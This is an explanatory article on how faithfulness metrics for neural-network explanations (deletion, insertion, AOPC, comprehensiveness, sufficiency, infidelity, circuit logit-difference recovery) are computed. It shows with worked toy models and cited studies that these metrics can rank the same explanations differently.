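# Disagreement among faithfulness metrics for evaluating explanations

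## What a faithfulness score is and how it is computed

Faithfulness metrics are formulas that score how accurately an explanation of a neural network's output reflects what the network did. A modern network has millions or billions of learned weights, and reading them does not reveal why a particular input led to a particular output. Researchers have therefore devised many explanation methods, which produce simpler accounts of an output, and many metrics for comparing those explanations. Most metrics remove part of the input or part of the network and measure how much the output changes. The metrics often disagree. One may rate explanation A above explanation B while another, applied to the same model and input, rates B above A. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) point out in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that the choice of metric then partly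 determines which explanation is rated more faithful.

Faithfulness has practical consequences. US law requires lenders that reject an applicant to state their principal reasons, and researchers have proposed using explanation methods to generate those statements. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) describe a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's reasoning. They suggest that the worst case may be an explanation that is convincing but does not match what the model did.

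### Three forms of explanation

An attribution gives every input feature (a pixel, a word, a column in a table) an importance score. LIME, SHAP and Integrated Gradients are well-known attribution methods. LIME fits a simple linear model to the network's outputs on altered copies of the input. SHAP estimates how much each feature adds to the output on average, across all subsets of the other features. Integrated Gradients adds up the output's sensitivity to each feature along a path from a neutral reference input to the real one. An attribution is faithful to the extent that the high-scoring features are the ones that drove the output. Under a stricter definition, the scores must also match the sizes of the features' effects.

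A rationale is a subset of the input features, without scores, presented as the important ones. For example, if a classifier labels a film review positive, the rationale might be two sentences from the review. It is faithful if the model relied on those sentences. Researchers often turn an attribution into a rationale by keeping the *k* features with the highest scores, so the same metric can evaluate both.

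A circuit is a subset of the network's components and connections that researchers claim carries out some task. It explains the inside of the network, and it is faithful if the subset alone behaves the same way on the task as the whole network.

### Why there is no answer key

A data set of photographs can include the correct label for each photograph but not the correct explanation of a trained network's output, because nobody knows in advance which pixels the network used. Human annotations cannot replace the missing explanation. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) gives the example of a car on a road. If an annotator draws a box around the car, an explanation that highlights the road is marked down, even if the classifier relied on the road to answer "car". Jacovi and Goldberg separate faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. They argue that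 human judgment can only measure plausibility, since people who understood the model well enough to check an explanation would not need one.

Testing whether explanations help users perform better does not show whether the explanations are faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when the model is wrong. Users would quickly learn when to trust the model and would make better decisions, but the highlights would have nothing to do with how the model reached its answer.

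Except in small networks built so that researchers know the algorithm inside, faithfulness has to be tested by experiments on the model itself. If an explanation marks certain words as important, erasing them should change the output, and erasing the others should not. This test is reasonable, but it assumes that the parts of an input contribute independently, an assumption Jacovi and Goldberg state but do not endorse. Suppose a review contains both "wonderful" and "superb", and either word is enough to make the model confident. Erasing one barely changes the output, although the model was using both. Jacovi and Goldberg also prefer a graded score to a yes-or-no verdict on whether a method is faithful. They think such a verdict is unproductive because any explanation simplifies the model, so a determined critic will always find a counterexample.

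### The removal recipe

The metrics for attributions and rationales follow a common procedure.

1. Rank the features by importance score. (A rationale skips this step, since it is already a set.)
2. Decide what to take out and how much at a time. Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, sort removal metrics into those that run the model on the explanation alone and those that run it on everything except the explanation.
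3. Choose a replacement value. An image classifier expects a full grid of pixels, so something has to go where the removed pixels were: black, grey, noise, a blur.
4. Run the model on each altered input and record its confidence in the original output.
5. Turn the recorded confidences into one number.

Steps 2, 3 and 5 all contain settings that the researcher must fix before computing a score. The published metrics fix them differently, often for reasons that are individually sensible. Petsiuk and colleagues use two replacement values in one paper. When they remove pixels, they overwrite them with a constant, because a good classifier can fill in a small blurred patch from its surroundings. When they add pixels, they start from a blurred copy of the photograph instead of a blank canvas, because sharp-edged patches on a blank canvas can look like objects (an oval patch may pass for a balloon).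 They note that the blurred start also gives every method a higher score. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, fill removed regions with random values, because they consider a region important if replacing its content in *arbitrary* ways lowers the model's score. All these replacements can produce images unlike anything in the model's training data, a problem that researchers have studied in separate experiments.

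### Deletion and insertion

Petsiuk and colleagues introduced the pair of metrics that image researchers still use widely. For deletion, remove the features from most to least important and plot the model's confidence against the fraction removed. The score is the area under that curve. Lower is better, since removing the features that matter should make the confidence collapse early. For insertion, begin with an empty or blurred input, add the features in the same order, and again take the area under the curve. Higher is better. If $f_0, f_1, \dots, f_M$ are the confidences recorded over $M$ equal steps, and straight lines join the points, both areas are

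$$\frac{1}{M}\left(\frac{f_0+f_M}{2}+\sum_{i=1}^{M-1} f_i\right).$$

Suppose a classifier labels film reviews positive or negative, and its confidence that "This film is wonderful" is positive is 0.90. An explanation method gives "wonderful" a score of 0.30, "film" 0.06, "is" 0.04 and "This" 0. All the numbers are invented, and □ marks a blanked word.

| Words changed | Deletion input | Confidence | Insertion input | Confidence |
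|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | This film is wonderful | 0.90 | □ □ □ □ | 0.50 |
| 1 | This film is □ | 0.60 | □ □ □ wonderful | 0.80 |
| 2 | This □ is □ | 0.55 | □ film □ wonderful | 0.85 |
| 3 | This □ □ □ | 0.50 | □ film is wonderful | 0.90 |
| 4 | □ □ □ □ | 0.50 | This film is wonderful | 0.90 |

Deletion is (0.45 + 0.60 + 0.55 + 0.50 + 0.25) / 4, or about 0.59. Insertion is (0.25 + 0.80 + 0.85 + 0.90 + 0.45) / 4, or about 0.81. A bad explanation that ranked the words in reverse would get 0.81 for deletion and 0.59 for insertion, so both metrics distinguish the two. But the scores depend on the settings. Removing or adding two words at a time instead of one changes the original explanation's scores to 0.625 and 0.775, with the same model and word ranking. The stopping point also varies between studies. According to *Explanation-based Training with Differentiable Insertion/Deletion Metric-aware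 Regularizers* (2023), the usual practice is to go through every pixel, but some studies stop after 3.6%, 30% or 50% of them.

Petsiuk and colleagues introduced deletion and insertion in a paper that scored four explanation methods on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, using two classifiers. The two metrics ranked the methods in the same order for both classifiers, with the paper's own method first.

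### AOPC, and removing from either end

AOPC, the area over the perturbation curve, is a few years older. Samek and colleagues remove regions of an image in ranked order and average the drop in the model's output:

$$\text{AOPC}=\frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{k=0}^{L}\left(f(x^{(0)})-f(x^{(k)})\right),$$

where $x^{(0)}$ is the intact image and $x^{(k)}$ is the image after $k$ removals. They then average over all the images in the data set. They call the order "most relevant first", or MoRF, and with that order a higher AOPC is better. In their experiments each region was a square of 9 by 9 pixels, and they stopped after 100 regions, which is 15.7% of the image.

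AOPC in MoRF order is close to the deletion score with its direction reversed, so a high AOPC corresponds to a low deletion score. If both use the same steps and the same replacement value, and both continue until the whole input has been removed, they rank any two explanations of the same output identically. This is because they otherwise differ only in how they treat the two endpoints, which don't depend on the order of removal. If one of them stops after removing 15.7% of the input, their rankings can differ.

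Researchers can also remove the least relevant features first (LeRF). The output should then stay close to its original value for as long as possible, so a *lower* AOPC is better. If both use the same replacement value, a LeRF run passes through the same inputs as an insertion run, in reverse order.

### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

For text, the standard pair comes from DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a collection of seven language data sets in which human annotators marked the supporting passages. Write $f(x)$ for the model's confidence in its original prediction, $x_{\setminus R}$ for the input without the rationale $R$, and $x_R$ for the rationale alone:

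$$\text{comprehensiveness}=f(x)-f(x_{\setminus R}),\qquad \text{sufficiency}=f(x)-f(x_R).$$

High comprehensiveness is good because the model should lose confidence without the words it relied on, and low sufficiency is good because those words alone should nearly preserve the prediction. The name "sufficiency" is slightly misleading, since a score of 0.6 means that the rationale was far from sufficient. To score an attribution, DeYoung and colleagues either cut it off at the average length of the human annotators' rationales for that data set, or average the scores over the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words. They also call this average AOPC. They describe how to measure faithfulness as an open question.

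Their own results suggest that the two metrics can disagree. They scored attributions from attention weights (how strongly the model weights each word when combining them) and from simple gradients (how sensitive the output is to each word). On film reviews, gradients had better comprehensiveness (0.142 against 0.129), but attention had better sufficiency (0.097 against 0.112, where lower is better). The same reversal appears on five of the seven data sets. The gaps in sufficiency are small, around 0.01, so I would not put much weight on any one of them.

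Readers who compare papers should check which "sufficiency" they are looking at, because at least three formulas go by that name.

- The original, above, where lower is better.
- A sign-flipped version. Hsia and colleagues use $f(x_R)-f(x)$, so that higher is better, and say plainly that they have negated the original.
- An average over the whole ranking. Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024), in *Normalized AOPC*, remove the lowest-ranked features first, one at a time until none remain, and average the drop in output. Lower is better.

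The last of these changes more than notation. Removing the least important words is the same as keeping the most important ones, so the idea matches the average in ERASER. But ERASER's average never keeps more than half of the text, while Edin and colleagues' version counts every length equally, including nearly complete texts and the empty one. They also divide by the number of removals $N$, where Samek and colleagues divide by $L+1$, so the two versions of AOPC give different values for identical runs.

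### Faithfulness correlation and infidelity

The metrics so far use only the order of the features or which features fall in the top group. Two others use the attribution scores $\phi_i$. For the first, *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations* (Bhatt, Weller and Moura, 2020) draws random subsets $S$ of a fixed size and replaces the features in each. It then correlates the sum of the attributions in each subset with the change in output, across the subsets.

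$$\text{faithfulness correlation}=\underset{S}{\text{corr}}\left(\sum_{i\in S}\phi_i,\; f(x)-f(x_{\setminus S})\right)$$

A higher score is better, and the maximum is 1. The researcher has to pick the subset size and the replacement value. For the replacement value, Bhatt and colleagues list an input on which the model's output is near zero, the average of the training data, and values from a generative model, without settling on one. They also warn that sampling only some of the subsets may give an inaccurate estimate.

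Infidelity, from Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, is stricter. Let $I$ be a random perturbation that the experimenter subtracts from the input. The attributions yield a prediction of how far the output will move, $I^\top\phi$, and infidelity is the average squared error of that prediction:

$$\text{infidelity}=\mathbb{E}_I\left[\left(I^\top\phi-\left(f(x)-f(x-I)\right)\right)^2\right].$$

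Lower infidelity is better. Yeh and colleagues designed the score to replace an earlier correlation measure, which only allowed setting features to zero and which they found awkward to optimize. Their definition doesn't fix the distribution of the perturbation $I$, and they prove that the choice of distribution determines which explanation has the lowest infidelity. If $I$ is a tiny change to one feature at a time, the best explanation is the plain gradient. If $I$ sets one feature to zero, the best is occlusion, which scores each feature by the drop in output when that feature alone is removed. With a particular weighting over subsets of features, the best is the Shapley value, which SHAP estimates. For occlusion and Shapley values, the match holds after multiplying the explanation by the input. So "lowest infidelity" means little unless readers know which perturbations were used.

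Back to the four-word review. Suppose that blanking single words gives confidences of 0.60 without "wonderful", 0.88 without "film", and 0.90 without "is" or without "This". Take "wonderful" as the rationale, and for the last two metrics blank one word at a time, coding a word as 1 when present and 0 when blank. One explanation then has all these scores:

| Metric | Score | Better | What it uses from the attribution |
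|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 0.59 | lower | order |
| Insertion | 0.81 | higher | order |
| AOPC, MoRF, dividing by $L+1$ | 0.29 | higher | order |
| AOPC, MoRF, dividing by $N$ | 0.36 | higher | order |
| Comprehensiveness | 0.30 | higher | top word |
| Sufficiency, original | 0.10 | lower | top word |
| Sufficiency, sign-flipped | −0.10 | higher | top word |
| Sufficiency, lowest-ranked removed first | 0.14 | lower | order |
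| Faithfulness correlation | 0.99 | higher | scores, up to scale |
| Infidelity | 0.0008 | lower | exact scores |

Doubling every importance score would raise infidelity more than thirtyfold, to about 0.027, and leave every other row unchanged. That would count as a worse explanation only if the scores were meant to predict the size of an effect.

### Circuits

The same idea applies inside the network. Researchers treat a language model as a graph whose nodes are components, such as attention heads, and whose edges are the connections that carry one component's output to another. Attention heads move information between the positions of tokens (words or pieces of words). In a much-studied case, *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) examined how GPT-2 small, an early language model, completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a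 drink to", where the right answer is "Mary". The paper identified a circuit of 26 attention heads for this task. To test such a circuit, researchers leave it intact and ablate everything outside it, which means overwriting those activations (the internal values that the components compute) so that the information they carried is lost. The replacement values are again a setting, and can be zeros, averages or values from another sentence. Wang and colleagues chose averages, partly because later components may depend on the usual activation level, which zeros would destroy. The test resembles sufficiency because it measures how much of the model's behavior remains when only the explanation is kept.

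The usual score is the logit difference recovered. A logit is the raw score that the model gives to each possible next token before it converts the scores to probabilities, and the logit difference here is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Wang and colleagues measured an average difference of 3.56 for the full model. Write $\Delta_{\text{full}}$ for the full model's logit difference and $\Delta_{\text{circuit}}$ for the difference that remains after ablating everything outside the circuit. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, give the score as the second in percent of the first:

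$$\text{logit difference recovered}=100\cdot\frac{\Delta_{\text{circuit}}}{\Delta_{\text{full}}}.$$

At 100%, the circuit prefers "Mary" exactly as strongly as the full model does. The original test gave 87%, a logit difference of about 3.1. A negative value means that the circuit prefers "John". The score can also exceed 100%. Each input-level metric has one direction that is always better, but this score is best at 100%, so 130% is a mismatch too. Overshooting is quite possible in practice because some components reduce the model's preference for the right answer. Wang and colleagues found such attention heads in GPT-2 small, and a circuit that leaves them out may prefer "Mary" more strongly than the full model does.

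More recent work changes the zero point and deals with overshooting explicitly. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for methods that find circuits, subtract the score of a model with every component ablated, $m(\varnothing)$, from both halves of the fraction:

$$f=\frac{m(\mathcal{C})-m(\varnothing)}{m(\mathcal{N})-m(\varnothing)},$$

where $m$ is the logit difference, $\mathcal{C}$ the circuit and $\mathcal{N}$ the full network. Now 0 means that the circuit recovers nothing beyond the fully ablated model, and 1 means that it matches the full one. They compute $f$ at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the network's edges to all of them, and report two summaries, because they found that researchers had been using the word "faithfulness" for two different goals. The area under the curve of $f$ suits a search for the components that help with the task, and higher is better.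 The area between the curve and 1 suits a search for everything that matters, including the components that hurt, and 0 is best. A method whose circuits overshoot gains on one summary and loses on the other. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), the report on a competition to locate circuits in language models, uses both.

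## Small models in which the metrics provably disagree

DeYoung and colleagues reported reversals between comprehensiveness and sufficiency, but the gaps in sufficiency were so small that the reversals could be noise. In a model with three or four features, a reader can compute every score by hand, which rules out noise. Every combination of present and absent features is also an ordinary input to such a model, so no score depends on out-of-distribution inputs. If two metrics still rank the same explanations differently, the disagreement comes from their definitions.

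### Where the metrics agree

An additive model gives each feature a fixed weight and outputs the sum of the weights of the features that are present. A removed feature contributes zero. Let $W$ be the sum of all the weights and $w(R)$ the sum over a rationale $R$. Removing $R$ leaves an output of $W-w(R)$, and keeping only $R$ leaves $w(R)$, so

$$\text{comprehensiveness}=W-(W-w(R))=w(R),\qquad \text{sufficiency}=W-w(R).$$

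The two scores always add up to $W$. If one rationale has a comprehensiveness 2 points higher than another, its sufficiency is 2 points lower, which is also better. The metrics therefore rank any two rationales identically. (Researchers usually compare rationales of equal size, because adding any feature with a positive weight improves both scores.)

This agreement holds only partly even for a model as simple as logistic regression, which adds up weights in the same way but then passes the total through an S-shaped curve to get a probability. Because the curve always rises, both metrics still rank the rationales for a single input by their total weight, but averages over several inputs can disagree. Suppose two reviews have four words each, two with weight 2 and two with weight 0. The model's probability is 0.98 for a full review, 0.88 with one of the weighted words blanked and 0.50 with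 both blanked. Method M selects one weighted word and one weightless word in each review. Method N selects both weighted words in the first review and neither in the second.

| | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Method M, each review | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Method N, first review | 0.48 | 0 |
| Method N, second review | 0 | 0.48 |
| Method N, average | 0.24 | 0.24 |

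On each review, the same method scores better on both metrics, but when the scores are averaged across reviews, as they usually are in published comparisons, N scores better on comprehensiveness and M scores better on sufficiency.

### Infidelity and the size of the scores

Infidelity can disagree with both metrics even when the model is exactly additive, because it uses the attribution values and not only their order. For a model with weights 6, 3 and 1, if infidelity is computed by blanking one feature at a time, the score is the average squared difference between each attribution value and its feature's weight.

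The attribution (6, 3, 1) has an infidelity of 0. Multiplying every value by ten raises the infidelity to 1,242 but keeps the features in the same order, so the comprehensiveness and sufficiency of the top-ranked feature stay at 6 and 4. The attribution (1, 3, 6), which ranks the features backwards, has an infidelity of only 16.7, but its top feature has a comprehensiveness of 1 and a sufficiency of 9, both much worse. Infidelity is therefore better for the backwards attribution than for the scaled one, while the other two metrics are better for the scaled one.

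The penalty for the tenfold attribution is an accident of units if its values only express relative importance, so *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (2022) computes infidelity with a correction that Yeh and colleagues called optimal scaling. It multiplies the attribution by the constant that makes its predictions fit best:

$$\beta=\frac{\mathbb{E}_I\left[I^\top\phi\,\left(f(x)-f(x-I)\right)\right]}{\mathbb{E}_I\left[(I^\top\phi)^2\right]}.$$

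With this correction the tenfold attribution gets a perfect 0 and the backwards one gets 12.1, so infidelity agrees with the other metrics again. However, the formula allows $\beta$ to be negative. The attribution (−6, −3, −1) gets $\beta=-1$ and a perfect score of 0, although every sign is wrong and its highest-ranked feature is the one that matters least. The correction is an option that is off by default in Captum, a code library for explaining neural networks, according to its *Metrics* documentation. Two researchers using the library on the same explanations could therefore get opposite rankings if only one switched it on.

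### Redundancy and joint dependence

In the additive model, a feature's contribution never depends on which other features are present. The next two models include such interactions. The first outputs 1 if feature 1 OR feature 2 is present, and 0 otherwise. The second outputs 1 if feature 1 AND feature 2 are present, and 0 otherwise. Both features are present in the input.

| Model | Rationale | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
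|---|---|---|---|
| OR | feature 1 | 0 (worst) | 0 (best) |
| AND | feature 1 | 1 (best) | 1 (worst) |
| OR and AND | both features | 1 (best) | 0 (best) |

In the OR model, the features are redundant. Removing feature 1 changes nothing if feature 2 remains, and feature 1 alone is enough to produce the output. An incomplete rationale containing only feature 1 therefore scores badly on comprehensiveness and well on sufficiency. In the AND model, the output requires both features. Removing feature 1 eliminates the output, but feature 1 alone can't produce it, so the same rationale scores well on comprehensiveness and badly on sufficiency. For example, if a review calls a film "not bad", deleting "not" may well flip the prediction, but "not" alone gives little information about the film.

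A rationale that names both features gets perfect scores in both models, so the metrics disagree when the rationale is too short to include all the interacting features. This is common because researchers usually fix the length in advance.

Adding a third feature turns these splits into ranking reversals between the rationales {1} and {3}. Suppose the OR (or the AND) of features 1 and 2 contributes 0.6 to the output, and feature 3 independently contributes 0.4.

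| Model | Comprehensiveness of {1} | Comprehensiveness of {3} | Sufficiency of {1} | Sufficiency of {3} |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| AND | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.6 |

In the OR model comprehensiveness favors {3} and sufficiency favors {1}. In the AND model it is the other way round.

The same pattern holds in any model. Write $x_\varnothing$ for the input with everything removed, and define

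$$J(R)=f(x)+f(x_\varnothing)-f(x_R)-f(x_{\setminus R}).$$

Adding the definitions of the two metrics gives

$$\text{comprehensiveness}+\text{sufficiency}=f(x)-f(x_\varnothing)+J(R).$$

The difference $f(x)-f(x_\varnothing)$ is the same for every rationale, so $J(R)$ contains all the interaction between the rationale and the rest of the input. It is zero in an additive model, negative when the rationale and the rest duplicate each other, and positive when each depends on the other. When the two metrics rank a pair of rationales in opposite orders, one rationale has both the higher comprehensiveness and the higher (worse) sufficiency, so it must also have the larger $J$. In such a pair, comprehensiveness favors the rationale that depends more on the rest of the input, and sufficiency favors the one that the rest could more easily replace.

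Text contains a lot of redundancy. DeYoung and colleagues expected the passages their annotators marked to be sufficient for a judgment but not necessarily comprehensive, since a reader can stop once the evidence is convincing. They collected additional annotations marking all the supporting evidence for the three data sets with the longest documents. Even if several passages are equivalent to a human reader, a model might rely on only one of them.

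Redundancy and joint dependence also occur inside networks, where they affect tests of circuits. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) compares two experiments that resemble comprehensiveness and sufficiency. In "noising", researchers run the model on a normal prompt but replace a component's activations with those from a corrupted prompt. If the behavior breaks, the component was necessary. In "denoising", they do the reverse, and the component was sufficient if its normal activations restore the behavior on the corrupted prompt.

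Their made-up example is a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron there combines the two words and raises the score of "Prize". Noising picks out the head, the neuron and both words, because corrupting any of them stops the model from answering correctly. Denoising one part at a time picks out only the neuron. Restoring the head's output alone doesn't help while "Peace" is still corrupted, but restoring the neuron's output recovers the answer even if everything before it is corrupted.

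The order of testing can matter too. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) considers a search that denoises one component at a time and discards it if the output doesn't change. For an AND of two components, the search discards whichever it tests first and keeps the other.

Trained networks also contain OR-like structures. Heimersheim and Nanda point to the circuit for "Mary" and "John" in GPT-2 small. If researchers ablate one of the heads that normally supply the right name, backup heads compensate for about 70% of the lost effect, according to research that Heimersheim and Nanda cite. The original head still looks important, but much less so than it would without the backups.

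The disagreement between sufficiency and comprehensiveness has a limit. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) defines a set of features as sufficient if keeping only that set leaves the output within some tolerance of the original, and as necessary if removing it brings the output within the same tolerance of the baseline. A sufficient set need not be necessary, because important features may remain outside it. But a sufficient set and a necessary set must share at least one feature if the tolerance is less than half the distance between the original output and the baseline, and if the sufficient set remains sufficient when features are added. The second condition always holds in a monotone model, where adding a feature never lowers the output. In such a model, a rationale that is nearly perfect on sufficiency must therefore share at least one feature with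 any rationale that is nearly perfect on comprehensiveness. This guarantee doesn't extend to rationales that score in the middle range, as most real ones do.

### Three metrics, three winners

Shanklin and colleagues built a four-feature model in which infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness each pick a different winner. They call two metrics rank-non-equivalent if there are two explanations of the same model output that the metrics rank in opposite orders. Their model has these outputs:

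| Features present | Output |
|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 20 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 19 |
| 1, 2, 4 | 18 |
| 1, 3, 4 | 17 |
| 2, 3, 4 | 8 |
| 2, 3 | 7 |
| 3, 4 | 6 |
| 1, 4 | 5 |
| 1, 2 | 1 |
| one feature or none | 0 |

The three scores don't depend on the pairs {1, 3} and {2, 4}. The full input scores 20, so removing feature 1, 2, 3 or 4 alone lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 or 1 points, respectively. The candidate explanations are the attributions A = (12, 3, 2, 1), B = (2, 4, 3, 1) and C = (2, 1, 4, 3). For sufficiency and comprehensiveness, the rationale is the two features with the highest values: {1, 2} for A, {2, 3} for B and {3, 4} for C.

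For attribution A, keeping only features 1 and 2 leaves an output of 1, so sufficiency is 20 − 1 = 19. Removing them leaves features 3 and 4, with an output of 6, so comprehensiveness is 20 − 6 = 14. Infidelity compares each attribution's scores with the four drops in output from blanking one feature at a time. For attribution B the errors are −10, 1, 1 and 0, so infidelity, the mean of their squares, is 102 / 4 = 25.5.

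| Metric | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity (lower is better) | 0 | 25.5 | 28 | A |
| Sufficiency (lower is better) | 19 | 13 | 14 | B |
| Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | 14 | 15 | 19 | C |

Comprehensiveness ranks the three attributions in the reverse order of infidelity, mainly because features 3 and 4 are redundant. Removing either one alone lowers the output by only 1 or 2 points, but removing both lowers it by 19. Infidelity tests only single removals here, so it favors attribution A for ranking the two features last, while comprehensiveness favors attribution C for selecting both. Sufficiency favors attribution B because keeping only features 2 and 3 gives a higher output than keeping either of the other two candidate pairs.

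The model is monotone, so the reversals don't depend on the output rising when evidence is removed. Shanklin and colleagues note that dividing the outputs and attributions by 20 turns the outputs into probabilities and leaves all the rankings unchanged. With optimal scaling, the infidelities become 0, 24.1 and 27.5, in the same order as before.

Shanklin and colleagues attribute the differences between the metrics to choices that the idea of faithfulness leaves open. A single pair of explanations is enough to prove that these metrics are not rank-equivalent, so larger samples or more careful measurement can't make them interchangeable in general. But Shanklin and colleagues chose the outputs to produce the reversals, so it takes experiments on trained networks to estimate how often such networks behave this way, or how often real explanation methods produce pairs like these. Some of the margins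 are also small. Attributions B and C differ by only 1 point out of 20 on sufficiency, which many researchers would treat as a tie. Edin and colleagues also use toy models, but to examine whether AOPC scores are comparable across different models.

The same table of outputs gives the scores for other metrics and settings. For deletion and insertion, the score is the area under the curve of outputs as features are changed one at a time.

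| Metric and setting | A | B | C | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness, top feature only | 12 | 3 | 2 | A |
| Sufficiency, top feature only | 20 | 20 | 20 | tie |
| Sufficiency, top three features | 1 | 1 | 3 | A and B |
| Deletion (lower is better) | 6 | 8 | 7.25 | A |
| Insertion (higher is better) | 7.5 | 9 | 8.25 | B |
| Infidelity, two features blanked at a time | 79.8 | 108.8 | 105.2 | A |

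Deletion and insertion, the standard pair of metrics for images, also give conflicting rankings, with attribution A first on deletion and last on insertion. Comprehensiveness ranks all three attributions in the same order as infidelity when the rationale is one feature long, and in the reverse order when it is two features long.

The infidelity ranking also changes with the number of features blanked at a time. Attribution B beats attribution C when one is blanked, but C beats B when two are. (The two-feature calculation needs outputs for the pairs {1, 3} and {2, 4}. The table uses 5 for both, and any values from 0 to 8 give the same order.) *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of attribution methods, treats infidelity with different perturbations as different metrics.

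## Several metrics applied to the same explanations

To see whether metrics conflict on trained networks as well as on constructed examples, researchers take one model, compute one set of explanations for it, and score that set with several metrics. Any difference in the rankings then comes from the metrics. (Explanation methods also disagree with one another about which features matter, as *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) documents, but that is a different problem.)

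### A small image classifier

Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, ran the first systematic test of this kind. They trained one convolutional network, a standard design for images, on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny color photographs in ten classes. The network classified 86% of the test images correctly. For each of the 10,000 test images they computed attributions with four methods:

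- sensitivity analysis, which uses the size of the output's gradient at each pixel
- gradient × input, which multiplies that gradient by the pixel's value
- deep Taylor decomposition, which passes the output score back through the layers and gives every pixel a positive or zero score
- DeepSHAP, a fast approximation of SHAP for neural networks

They added a fifth map from a Sobel filter, an edge detector that marks sharp changes in brightness. The filter uses no information from the network, so its map can match what the network did only by coincidence.

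Tomsett and colleagues scored all five maps with AOPC in MoRF order, AOPC in LeRF order, and a third metric that its inventors called "faithfulness", though "single-pixel correlation" is a less confusing name. They ran each metric with two replacement values, the average color of the data set and a random color. The third metric replaces one pixel at a time and correlates each pixel's importance score with the resulting drop in output, so it resembles Bhatt and colleagues' faithfulness correlation with subsets of size one.

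Averaged over all the images, MoRF and LeRF gave opposite rankings. With average-color replacement, gradient × input had the best MoRF score and the worst LeRF score. The edge detector and deep Taylor decomposition had the best LeRF scores with either replacement value. Using LeRF alone would therefore have ranked the edge detector, which ignores the network, above SHAP. The edge detector did badly under MoRF and single-pixel correlation, although the average single-pixel correlation was close to zero for every method.

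Part of the explanation is that the two scores covered different pixels. Tomsett and colleagues removed at most 100 of the 1,024 pixels in a CIFAR-10 image, so MoRF tested the top tenth of each ranking and LeRF the bottom tenth. The 824 pixels in between affected neither score, and an attribution can easily be right about one end of the ranking and wrong about the other.

Tomsett and colleagues suggest two more specific causes. First, the edge detector and deep Taylor decomposition both give low scores to large blocks of uniform color. Replacing such a block with the average color removes little information that a classifier could use, so the output barely changes and the LeRF score is good. Second, average-color replacement erases edges poorly. When every pixel along an edge changes to the same color, the edge remains with a different contrast, which worsens the MoRF scores of edge-like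 maps.

The other cause is negative scores. Gradient × input and SHAP give some pixels a negative score, which marks them as evidence against the predicted class. The LeRF runs treated the most negative pixels as the least relevant and removed them first, ahead of pixels with scores near zero. Both methods did worse under LeRF than a random order of removal. If the negative scores were right, removing those pixels should have raised the network's confidence, but on 59% of the images the network was already more than 99% confident, so its confidence could barely rise. Among the 1,600 images with confidence of 0.8 or less, both methods beat the random order.

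### Reliability, as psychologists measure it

Nobody had the correct attributions for this network, so Tomsett and colleagues could not check whether the metrics were valid, meaning that they measure what they are supposed to measure. They checked reliability instead, since a metric that gives inconsistent results can't be valid. Psychologists do the same with tests of personality or ability, which also have no answer key to compare with. In the analogy the network is the person being tested, the explanation methods are a battery of tests, and each image is a rater who administers the battery. Three questions from psychological testing then apply:

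- Do different images produce the same ranking of the methods? (inter-rater reliability)
- When one method scores well on an image, do the others score well on it too? (inter-method reliability)
- Do different metrics give similar scores to the same maps? (internal consistency)

Only the last of these compares metrics with one another. The first two concern each metric separately.

For the first question they used Krippendorff's alpha,

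$$\alpha=1-\frac{D_o}{D_e},$$

where $D_o$ is the disagreement observed between the images' rankings and $D_e$ is the disagreement that chance would produce. An alpha of 1 means that every image gives the same ranking, and 0 means that the rankings are random. With thousands of images and no ties, alpha is almost exactly the average rank correlation between the rankings from two randomly chosen images. If one image ranks the five maps A, B, C, D, E and another ranks them C, B, A, E, D, their rank correlation is 0.5.

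Few of the alphas came close even to that.

| Metric | Average color, with edge detector | Average color, without | Random color, with edge detector | Random color, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoRF, 20 pixels removed | 0.29 | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| MoRF, 100 pixels removed | 0.48 | 0.37 | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| LeRF, 20 pixels removed | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.15 |
| LeRF, 100 pixels removed | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
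| Single-pixel correlation | 0.18 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.09 |

The highest value is 0.48, and researchers often treat anything below 0.65 as unreliable. The edge detector inflated the 0.48 figure because it ranked near the bottom on most images, which made the rankings look more consistent. Without it, the value for the same metric is 0.37.

Fresz, Loercher and Huber (2024), who adopted the same test for some new metrics in *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations*, give the practical reason for wanting a high alpha. A ranking that holds on nearly all the test images will probably hold on the next image, so a user can pick one method and keep it. A low alpha is weaker evidence that a metric is wrong, because one method may really be more faithful on frogs and another on trucks, and an accurate metric would then have a low alpha too. Tomsett and colleagues found that frog images got better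 MoRF scores, worse LeRF scores and better single-pixel correlations than other classes, but left the reasons open.

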